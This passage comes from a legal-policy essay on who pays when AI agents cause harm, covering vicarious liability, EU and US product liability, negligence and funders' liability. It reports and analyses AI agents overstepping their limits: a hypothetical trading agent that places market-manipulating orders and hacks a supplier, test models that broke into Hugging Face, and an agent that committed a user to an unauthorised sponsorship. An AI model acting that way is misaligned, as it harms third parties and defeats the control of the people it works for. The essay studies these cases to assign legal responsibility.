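A legislature could create a wider duty, for example by requiring deployers to ensure that their agents do not enter other people's systems without permission. If the duty were only to ensure that the agent acted with reasonable care, a court would still need a standard for judging the agent. It would probably ask what a competent human would have done, the same comparison that Rhode Island's bills would require.

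### Whether false orders and a break-in are part of the job

If a court did treat the agent as an employee, the false orders would be easy to connect with its job. The company had told it to trade, and it placed the orders while trading. An instruction to obey the law would not protect the company. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival bus, although his employer had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. The bus company was liable because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way.

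The company has a better argument about the break-in, because it had not authorised the agent to enter the supplier's private systems. It could rely on *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). An internal auditor at the supermarket chain was given the task of sending payroll data to its outside auditors. He also published the data of almost 100,000 employees online, because he resented an earlier disciplinary process. The Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable because, although the job had given him the opportunity, he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business.

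That reasoning usually counts against a deployer, because an agent rarely has a purpose of its own. If the trading agent broke in to get prices sooner, it was trying to do what the company wanted. A closer human comparison is a journalist who hacks phones to get stories, and British newspaper publishers have paid damages for that. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were likewise trying to complete the test they had been given.

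Yao would limit the deployer's liability differently. Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where an agent changes its own intermediate goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user, and compares it to an employee's "frolic and detour", a departure from the job for which the employer may not be liable. Responsibility could then move to the developer under product liability. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao treats the payment as outside what Heyneman had authorised.

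That is a good reason to doubt that Heyneman owed the money under a contract, but a weaker reason to excuse a deployer from paying for a tort, because *Limpus* shows that an employee can exceed their instructions and still be acting in the course of employment. If the Davos agent had lied to a sponsor to get the meeting, the lie would have served the agent's assigned task. Treating every unapproved step as a frolic would also excuse deployers in the cases where strangers most need protection.

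Sykes proposed a more useful test in a 1988 article on the limits of vicarious liability. He asked whether the business makes the wrong more likely. If an employee would have committed the same assault without the job, the employer's business did not cause it. The trading agent would not have attacked the supplier if the company had not sent it to look for prices and given it open internet access. Under this test, the company should pay for the break-in as well as the false orders.

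A harder case would be an agent that used a supplier's computers to mine cryptocurrency when this served no purpose of its deployer. Under the American test, which emphasizes purpose, the mining might fall outside the agent's job. Under Sykes's test it would probably fall inside, because the deployer's business gave the agent both its access to the computers and its reason to be running. Sykes's test seems better suited to AI here, since the agent has no other employer and no private life outside its work.

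### Who the employer is when several people give instructions

The trading agent takes instructions from more than one source. The developer trained it to behave in certain ways, and the company told it what to trade and which tools to use. A personal assistant like Alice's also takes instructions from a customer. Lior acknowledges that an agent may have several principals (people on whose behalf it acts) and would look for whoever controls it.

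Courts have faced this problem with borrowed workers. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm loading a ship, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The firm could tell the driver which cargo to move, but not how to work the crane, so the House of Lords held that the harbour authority was still the driver's employer. A clause in the hire contract stating that he was the firm's servant did not change the result.

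The comparison makes it harder to argue that only the deployer should pay. The developer resembles the harbour authority, because it shaped how the model works and charges others to use it, while the deployer resembles the firm that chose the cargo. Pinsent Masons report a similar tendency in the English statement, under which a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input.

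But a deployer usually controls much more than the firm on the docks did. It decides whether the agent can spend money without approval, what it can read and when it must stop. The Restatement suggests placing liability for a borrowed worker on whichever employer was better placed to prevent the injury. For the false orders, that is probably the trading company, which could monitor orders and cap their number. It is less clear who was better placed to prevent the break-in. The company gave the agent access to the open internet, but the developer may have known that the model tended to get round obstacles by hacking.

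A customer like Alice should seldom count as the employer. She asked for a place in a class and could not see how the agent would get it, much as someone who hires a cleaner through an agency does not train or supervise the cleaner. Company Y is closer to an employer because it built the assistant and offered it to the public. A professional trader who configures an agent and lets it trade is also closer to an employer than Alice is, even if another company supplied most of the software.

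A court can hold more than one employer liable for the same worker's act. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a worker supplied by one company and supervised by another crawled through ducting, broke a sprinkler and flooded a factory. The English Court of Appeal held both companies vicariously liable because both were entitled to control what he was doing. Each was liable for the full damage, and the court split the cost equally between them.

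If all the outside claims succeeded against the trading company alone, the claimants would still be $2.3m short. If the developer also counted as an employer, they could collect the rest from it.

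## The view that the developer should answer as a manufacturer

A claimant could also sue the developer under product liability law, which makes a manufacturer liable if a defect in its product harms someone, even someone who never dealt with the manufacturer. If an AI model counts as a product, the claimant doesn't have to show that the law on employees applies to the agent or that the company running it was careless. But they must show that the model was defective and that product liability covers this kind of harm. Both are difficult to show when an agent loses money.

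### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability divides defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. The manufacturer is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit has it.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a foreseeable risk.

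Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. If one copy tends to break into computers when an obstacle blocks its task, the others do too, which points to a design defect. A claimant might instead argue that this is a manufacturing defect, because the developer meant to build a law-abiding model and the finished one departed from that plan. The developer would then be liable however carefully it had trained the model. But courts would probably reject this argument, because it would make almost every shortcoming of training a manufacturing defect. A server on which an employee had accidentally left a safety filter switched off would be a clearer example of a manufacturing defect.

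A warning might persuade the trading company to restrict its agent's internet access. If the company ignored it, the warning would not protect the data supplier, which would never have seen it.

### Two tests for a model that breaks the law

American courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which courts usually judge by comparing it with a safer design that was reasonably available. California has let claimants use either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

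The break-in looks like a defect under the first test, because hardly anyone who tells an agent to collect share prices expects it to attack the company that sells them. The test is harder to apply to the false orders, because most people don't know how many orders a trading program should cancel. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court confined the test to cases where everyday experience shows how safe a product should be. Expectations can also fall, so if agents broke into computers every week, a developer could argue that nobody expected them to be safe.

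The second test depends on costs. Take the 200 careful companies again, whose agents each have a 0.5% chance per year of doing $1m of damage. Suppose the developer could add a monitor that cuts the chance to 0.1%:

reduction in expected harm = (0.005 − 0.001) × $1m = $4,000 per agent per year

The model without the monitor is probably defective if the monitor costs $2,500 per agent. At $6,000, the model passes the test, and the suppliers whose systems it damages have no claim.

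A court deciding whether the developer had been negligent would make much the same calculation, but the burden of proof can differ. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes California's standard jury instruction, under which the claimant must show only that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The developer must then prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

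Ramakrishnan also doubts that "design" is the right word for much of what goes wrong. A developer chooses a model's standing instructions, so a jury can sensibly ask whether other instructions would have been safer. But the developer finds the weights through an automated search. If the complaint is that the developer tested the model too little, asking a jury about "an alternative design" directs attention to the finished product instead of the testing. Catherine Sharkey, a leading advocate of product liability for AI, replies that claimants can cite choices about training data and testing as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product framework can still distort how much importance jurors give those choices.

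### Software and updates in the European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, and the recitals add that this covers AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. A model behind a chatbot is therefore a product, and its developer is a manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

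Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The developer could therefore be liable for a model that another company built into an agent. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and sells it or puts it into service. This could include a trading company that retrains a model in a way the developer had not foreseen and makes it more dangerous.

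Article 7 defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A developer therefore cannot lower the standard by releasing so many unsafe models that people stop expecting better, or avoid liability by listing every possible danger in a warning. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For losses the directive covers, this largely answers the argument that nobody could have foreseen what an agent would do.

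Manufacturers have traditionally had a defence if the defect arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11 keeps this defence, except for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. Suppose a hosted model behaves safely in March, an update in June makes it more willing to bypass access controls, and in July the model damages a customer's files. The developer cannot avoid liability by proving that the March version was safe.

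Under Article 13, a developer also cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party contributed to the damage, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The victim's own fault can still reduce that liability.

A manufacturer has a defence if it can prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers who have published tests showing that their models sometimes break rules would find this hard to prove about that general tendency, though they might still succeed over a particular weakness that no known test could have revealed. The directive lets countries exclude the defence under certain conditions. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Germany keeps it for most products.

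### Proving a defect without understanding the model

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. This gives developers a reason to keep usable records.

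The court must also presume a defect when the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or when it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Deleting a customer's family photographs while booking a restaurant would probably count as an obvious malfunction for an agent. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such defects, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

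A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps with logs showing that the customer had asked the agent to delete the photographs.

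These rules would solve many of the problems of proof that worried the Singapore lawyers, but few victims of a trading agent will benefit, because the directive excludes most of their losses.

### Injury, property and data, but not lost money

Article 6 gives a right to compensation for "only the following types of damage":

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
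- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property with an exclusively professional use;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally.

Lost money is not on the list, and Recital 24 includes pure economic loss among the kinds of damage that should not trigger liability by themselves. Article 5 also gives the right to compensation only to natural persons (human beings), so companies cannot claim for their own losses.

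A victim can recover money lost as a result of damage on the list, such as wages lost after an injury. This could occasionally help the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet. If a defective agent overwrites the only copy of the wallet's password, it has destroyed data, and the owner could argue that the lost coins are a financial consequence. The owner probably has no claim under the directive if the agent sends the coins to a stranger, as Lobstar Wilde did, because the transfer destroys nothing, even if the amount lost is the same.

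The rules on data produce other odd results. A freelancer who uses one laptop for work and family photographs can claim if a defective product damages the laptop, but not for the loss of a file with any professional use. The recitals also distinguish destroying data from leaking it. The customers whose documents Alice's assistant exposed would therefore have to rely on data protection law or some other claim.

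Article 15 prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit this liability. It does not affect terms that leave trading losses with the customer, because the directive does not cover lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts JPMorgan, which leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer, with the directive, which makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

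A European country could not extend its version of the directive to cover lost money, because Article 3 forbids stricter rules as well as weaker ones. It could still let victims recover that money under a separate liability regime.

### Which countries have passed the new rules

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for all 27 member states to put it into national law. Many will miss it. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) shows where nine central and eastern European member states stood in late November, while Reed Smith's survey of the whole EU dates from late summer. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law's rules on apps, software and AI apply from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues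 Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

| Latest reported position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Parliament has passed the law | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Draft or bill not yet passed in late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania, Slovenia |
| Draft prepared by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden |
| First steps but no published draft by late summer | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
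| No known public progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a country is late in implementing the directive, a victim there cannot normally rely on it against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

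Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software. But if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, then under the recitals it counts as a new product from that moment. A model released in November 2026 could come under the new rules after a major update.

### The withdrawn directive and the attempt to revive it

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which could have done more for people who lose money. It dealt with claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The directive would have applied to companies as well as individuals, and to any kind of damage that national law compensated. It could have helped someone in France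 who had lost only money, because French law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Hugging Face breach revived the argument. On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over it in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where the manufacturer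 has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP, is among those who see gaps in the law after the recent incidents, according to an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

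Kokalari and Virkkunen may be right that the AI Act gives regulators enough power, but a fine paid to a regulator does not compensate a victim. Van Sparrentak's comparison is weak for a different reason. The new directive already treats AI much like a phone charger, but it covers the damage if a charger burns down a house and not the loss if an agent empties its owner's bank account. A new act that covered testing but kept the same list of damage would still leave Hugging Face without a claim, because it is a company.

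### Goods in Britain and products in America

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower than the new directive. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which lawyers generally understand to exclude software supplied online, although a physical device can be defective because of the software inside it. In a 1996 case, a faulty program had led St Albans council to set its local tax too low. A Court of Appeal judge, Iain Glidewell, remarked that a disk containing a program was goods but the program alone was not. The council could still recover its lost money because it had a contract with the supplier.

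The Act covers death, injury and damage to private property, so adding software to its definition of a product would help few victims of a trading agent. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must implement the new directive by 9 December 2026 even though it is outside the EU. A developer could then be strictly liable for destroying someone's family photographs in Northern Ireland but not in England.

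According to Ramakrishnan, no US state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. A federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot built on a language model was a product. The case concerned a teenager's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A Missouri appeals court reached a similar conclusion about Lyft's taxi app in 2025, but a California trial court had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products.

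The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product liability principles. Ramakrishnan still lists it as a proposal in a 2026 article. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Even when software counts as a product, American product liability applies only if someone sells or commercially distributes it. It would not cover OpenAI's internal test, because OpenAI had not distributed the unreleased model used in the test. The EU directive is broader because it also covers products that a company develops for its own use and first uses commercially in the EU.

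None of this would do much for the victims in the trading example:

| Loss | EU directive | British 1987 Act | American product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5m in bad trades | No, lost money | No, lost money | No, a matter for the contract |
| $3m from false orders | No, lost money | No, lost money | Usually no, lost money |
| $1m from the break-in | No, the victim is a company | No, business property | Possibly, if the model is a product and the harm is property damage |

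### The case for judging developers by their care

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some changes, as the main basis for holding developers of foundation models liable. These are general-purpose models that can power many applications. Negligence applies whether a developer sells a model, tests it internally or lets a thief steal it, so it covers cases that product liability misses.

Negligence also allows a court to consider benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Suppose a model's hacking skills would earn its developer $5m, save the public $30m by exposing security flaws and cause $10m of harm through misuse. Releasing the model would bring society a net gain of $25m. A developer liable for all the harm would lose $5m by releasing the model and would therefore withhold it. Under negligence, a court could find that releasing it with reasonable safeguards was the right decision.

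Gabriel Weil objects that victims will struggle to prove that more testing would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a jury could infer causation if the defendant's act was wrongful because it raised the risk of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind then happened.

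Ramakrishnan accepts that ordinary negligence law has a more serious gap. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a consumer, the consumer generally has no claim, because the developer owes no duty to prevent purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. In clear cases of malfunction, the agent's behaviour alone would let a jury find the developer careless.

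Together, these changes could give the traders a way to recover their $3m. Placing false orders to mislead the market is a crime when a person does it, so the developer would owe the traders a duty of care, and the orders themselves might be enough to get the case to a jury. The duty would not apply if an agent distorted a price by accident. This limit is sensible because the argument for denying compensation is strongest in such cases. Unlike Rhode Island's 2026 bill, the proposal would let a developer avoid liability by showing that it had trained and tested the model carefully.

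Ramakrishnan does not rule out strict product liability for some egregious kinds of behaviour. He also thinks liability of any kind can discourage developers from looking for dangers, so he wants regulators or independent experts to check their work before anything goes wrong.

### When the user breaks securities law

Jack Solowey, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes making AI providers liable for their users' securities violations. Existing American law partly supports this position. A developer with millions of customers rarely knows what any one of them is trading, so it usually lacks the state of mind that these violations require. The Securities and Exchange Commission can already take action against anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a violator substantial help. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that private investors cannot sue such helpers under the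 main federal anti-fraud rule. If developers were automatically liable, they would have to police their customers' trading, which is impossible when customers run downloaded models on their own computers.

The case for protecting the developer is persuasive when a user asks a model to help plan false orders. The user chose to break the law, and a developer that took reasonable steps against misuse has done what anyone could fairly ask. The case is much less persuasive when the user asked only for lawful profits and the agent came up with the false orders itself. The user may then have committed no violation, since nobody intended to mislead the market. Protecting the developer as well would leave the traders who lost money with nobody to sue.

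### Accidents that nobody's carelessness caused

In *Liability for Robots* (2022), the economists Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi modelled a compromise between negligence and strict liability, which they call manufacturer residual liability. Under this rule, an operator whose carelessness causes an accident pays for it, and a careless victim bears the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if it was careful too.

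The rule gives operators and victims a reason to be careful, because care protects them from the loss. The manufacturer pays for the accidents that remain, so it has a reason to invest in safer technology. It will also add the expected cost to its prices, which discourages people from using robots that are not worth the risk.

The 200 careful companies show how this would work for agents. The developer would pay for the $1m of damage their agents are expected to cause each year, and could recover it by adding $5,000 to each annual licence. Now suppose that $600,000 a year of research would cut each agent's risk from 0.5% to 0.1%:

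reduction in expected damage = 200 × 0.004 × $1m = $800,000 a year

The developer would fund the research because it would save $200,000 a year overall. No single company would do so, even if liable for its own agent, because it would save only $4,000.

The price works less well if the developer charges everyone the same, because a company whose agent can only read price data would subsidise one whose agent can run code on the open internet. Developers could solve this by charging more for riskier permissions, though they would need to know how customers use their models. The rule also does not specify which losses count. If the law continues to exclude financial losses, the developer owes nothing towards the traders' $3m, regardless of who was careless.

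A worse problem arises when a careless deployer has too little money, because the victim can then recover less than if nobody had been at fault. The data supplier could collect its full $1m from the developer if the trading company had been careful. If the company had been careless, the supplier would have to claim against the company instead, and would receive only $425,000 if the traders' claims also succeeded.

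## When funders should pay, and what to do about agents with too little money

If every outside claim against the small trading company succeeded, its victims would still be $2.3m short. The funder may be rich enough to pay them, but most funders can lose only what they put in. Courts sometimes hold funders liable for more, mainly when they took part in the harm or helped to run the business. For other cases, a legislature could widen funders' liability or require deployers to set money aside before an agent starts work.

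### What each kind of funder risks

In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in cryptocurrency to Truth Terminal, an AI agent that posted on social media. The money was meant to pay for computing, upgrades and some human help, according to Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*. Andy Ayrey, the agent's creator, still prompted the model and posted what it wrote.

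Andreessen was a donor. If the agent had used his gift to defraud someone, the victim would most naturally have sued Ayrey, who ran it. Donors have no general duty to supervise how a recipient spends their money, so they would normally be liable only if they knowingly helped with the fraud.

Other funders expect a return, and many also get some influence over the business. Their risk depends largely on the investment's legal form and how they use that influence.

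| Funder | Normal limit of the loss | When the funder may owe more |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | The gift | Knowingly helping with a wrong |
| Lender | The loan | Knowingly helping with a wrong, or taking over the borrower's management |
| Shareholder | The price of the shares | Misusing the company's separate legal status, controlling a company that breaks securities law, or taking part in a wrong |
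| Limited partner | The investment | Taking part in a wrong or, in some places, in management |
| General partner | No limit | Always liable for the partnership's debts |
| Token holder | The price of the tokens | When a court treats the holder as a general partner |

### When shareholders owe more than their shares

Limited liability means that shareholders do not have to pay their company's debts. A court that disregards this protection "pierces the corporate veil". According to *How to Count AIs*, American courts may do so if the owners gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. English courts are stricter, and since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013) they have pierced the veil only when someone uses a company to evade an existing legal obligation.

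Even in America, courts rarely hold a company's owner liable just because the company has too little capital. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The taxi's owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance the law required. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on the claim as the pedestrian first pleaded it. A deployer could divide ten trading agents among ten companies in the same way.

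The law professor Robert Thompson studied about 1,600 American veil-piercing decisions in 1991. Courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of them, but never against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. Claimants succeeded less often in tort cases (31%) than in contract cases (42%), even though tort victims had no chance to check the company's finances beforehand.

American securities law can also make a shareholder liable. Under the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who controls a person or company that breaks the Act is liable too, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. A funder with 40% of the shares and the power to appoint directors might count as a controller. But the traders would first have to prove that the company broke the law, which is difficult if no human intended the false orders.

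Investors in Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as software on a blockchain, have faced claims of this kind. People who lost money on fraudulent tokens could not identify the sellers, so they sued the company that developed the exchange and three of its venture capital backers, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Union Square Ventures. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) calls the theory "bold" because it would have made the investors liable for funding a platform that others misused.

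Judge Katherine Polk Failla described *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* as a case of first impression, meaning that no court had decided the question before. She dismissed it in August 2023. In February 2025 an appeals court upheld her dismissal of the federal securities claims but told her to consider the state-law claims, the National Law Review reports.

Failla dismissed those claims too on 2 March 2026, this time permanently. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators* explains that aiding a fraud in New York requires actual knowledge of the fraud and substantial assistance. General warnings that the exchange attracted scams did not prove that the defendants knew about these particular tokens, and "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist" was not substantial assistance. Perkins Coie mentions only the exchange's creator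 and its chief executive as defendants at this stage, but Law360's *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc. et al* reports that the ruling also covered the venture capital backers.

On this reasoning, a funder would not be liable merely for having read that AI agents sometimes manipulate markets. Liability would be much more likely if the funder saw the company's agent placing false orders and then put in more money so that the agent could place larger ones.

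Investors who closely manage a business also risk liability. In March 2026 a federal court in California allowed claims to proceed against an investment firm over a data breach at PowerSchool, a school software company it had invested in. The claimants allege that the firm's cost-cutting weakened PowerSchool's security. The judge thought the alleged day-to-day involvement was "inconsistent" with being a mere investor, according to Simpson Thacher's *Southern District of California Denies Dismissal of Aiding and Abetting Claim* (2026). The claimants still have to prove their allegations.

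One of their claims is that the firm aided a wrong. California's test for this is wider than New York's. As quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), it says a defendant can be liable for substantial assistance if its own conduct also breached a duty to the victim, or if it knew that the other party was breaching one. If the trading company's funder had ordered it to save money by firing the person who reviewed the agent's orders, the traders could try a similar claim.

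### When voting makes an investor a partner

Some blockchain projects are run by a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how to run shared software. Some DAOs have no company behind them, so their members may not have limited liability.

Ooki DAO controlled software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. Its founders first ran the software through a limited liability company, then handed control to token holders in August 2021. America's derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, alleged that they did this to avoid regulation, and sued the DAO. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, and because of this default the judge took the regulator's factual allegations as true. In June 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission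 v. Ooki DAO* (2023), imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO to shut down its website.

The Ooki DAO judgment did not make any member personally liable, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. Ifrah Law quotes the CFTC's position that people join the DAO when they vote their tokens. But Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* notes that the judge did not make clear whether voting was the only test of membership, or whether the same test would decide who has to pay.

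Token holders came closer to personal liability in an earlier case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which users who had lost cryptocurrency in a hack of the same project sued for negligence. In March 2023 the judge accepted that holders of the project's voting tokens could be members of a general partnership, as Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains. General partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts, including those caused by another partner's carelessness.

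Another Californian judge, Vince Chhabria, applied this idea to large investors in November 2024. Lido DAO runs a service that pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards. It first raised money by selling tokens, mainly to Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, according to Goldman's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*. Andrew Samuels, who bought tokens later and sold them at a loss, claimed the tokens were illegal unregistered securities.

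Chhabria held that Samuels had plausibly alleged that the three firms were general partners. They had allegedly helped govern the DAO, and people who run a business together for profit form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership" (quoted in The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*). Chhabria dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it took part in governance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025). The ruling concerned only Samuels's allegations, and there appears to be no later decision on whether the evidence supports them.

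If the trading company were a DAO and its funder held 40% of the voting tokens, the funder might owe the entire $2.3m shortfall. A shareholder with the same stake and influence would normally owe none of it. Investors can reduce the risk by placing the DAO inside a limited liability company, and some American states, including Wyoming, have created a special type of company for this. They can also avoid voting, but then the agent may have no supervisor with money at risk.

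### How a lack of money weakens care

Like the workers in Sykes's argument, a company that can't pay for the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent that harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose the trading company has a 5% chance each year of causing the $4m of outside losses, and $60,000 of testing and monitoring would reduce the chance to 2%. The company has $1.7m to pay claims. The annual benefit of the precautions would be:

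for society: (5% − 2%) × $4m = $120,000
for the company, if strictly liable: (5% − 2%) × $1.7m = $51,000
for the company, if liable only for negligence: 5% × $1.7m = $85,000

The precautions benefit society more than they cost, but a company under strict liability would not pay for them. Under negligence it would, because a company that takes them owes nothing if an accident happens. Strict liability gives the company enough incentive to take precautions only if it has at least $2m, while negligence does so as long as it has at least $1.2m.

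This is an advantage of negligence when deployers are small, provided courts can tell whether a deployer was careful. But victims would still bear the cost of accidents that care did not prevent, as with the 200 careful companies.

The company's owners can make the problem worse by paying themselves its profits each year, so little is left when a claim arrives. Courts can reverse some payments made to cheat creditors or made by a company that was already insolvent, but they will not usually reverse an ordinary dividend paid years earlier, when the company was solvent and nobody expected a claim.

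### Making shareholders cover the gap

The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a more radical answer in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). If a company could not pay its tort victims, each shareholder would owe a portion of the shortfall equal to their portion of the shares. The trading company's funder, with a 40% stake, would owe $920,000.

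One proposal would make shareholders pay for harm to strangers when the company can't, but keep limited liability for contracts. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest or ask the owners for a guarantee, but a stranger whose computers are damaged by the company's agent can do neither. Limited liability therefore lets shareholders keep the profits of a dangerous business while strangers bear some of the losses. If shareholders had to cover those losses, they would pay less for shares in companies with dangerous agents, and managers would have a reason to make the agents safer.

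Under proportionate liability, no shareholder owes more because another is poor. This avoids a problem raised by defenders of limited liability, who argue that without it shareholders would have to monitor each other's wealth, because the richest would end up paying for everyone. To keep shareholders from escaping liability by selling when they hear of trouble, Hansmann and Kraakman suggested that liability should fall on whoever held the shares when the managers first learned that large claims were likely, or when victims sued, if that came earlier.

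Collecting the money would still be difficult. Someone with 0.01% of the trading company's shares would owe $230, less than the cost of suing them. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, argued in 1992 that investors could also evade the rule, because shares in dangerous companies would move to people American courts could not easily reach. California's experience gives the proposal some support. The state had proportionate shareholder liability until 1931, and when Mark Weinstein studied the change to limited liability, he found no sign that it had raised share prices, which suggests that the old rule had not worried investors much.

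Better evidence on whether limited liability affects care comes from research on pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), by the economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel, uses a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, to study this. Before that decision, courts in some parts of the country had fairly readily made parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. The Supreme Court held that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting plant itself or if there are grounds to pierce the veil.

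Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection with subsidiaries elsewhere, before and after the decision. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection. These plants had not increased production, and the evidence suggested that they had spent less on pollution control.

The study supports liability for funders who can direct the business, as a parent company can. It offers much less evidence about an investor with 2% of the shares and no seat on the board, who could neither order better testing nor cancel it. If a legislature adopted Hansmann and Kraakman's rule for AI agents, starting with large shareholders would be sensible, because they are easier to find and can demand better precautions before they invest.

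### Lenders who fear that monitoring makes them liable

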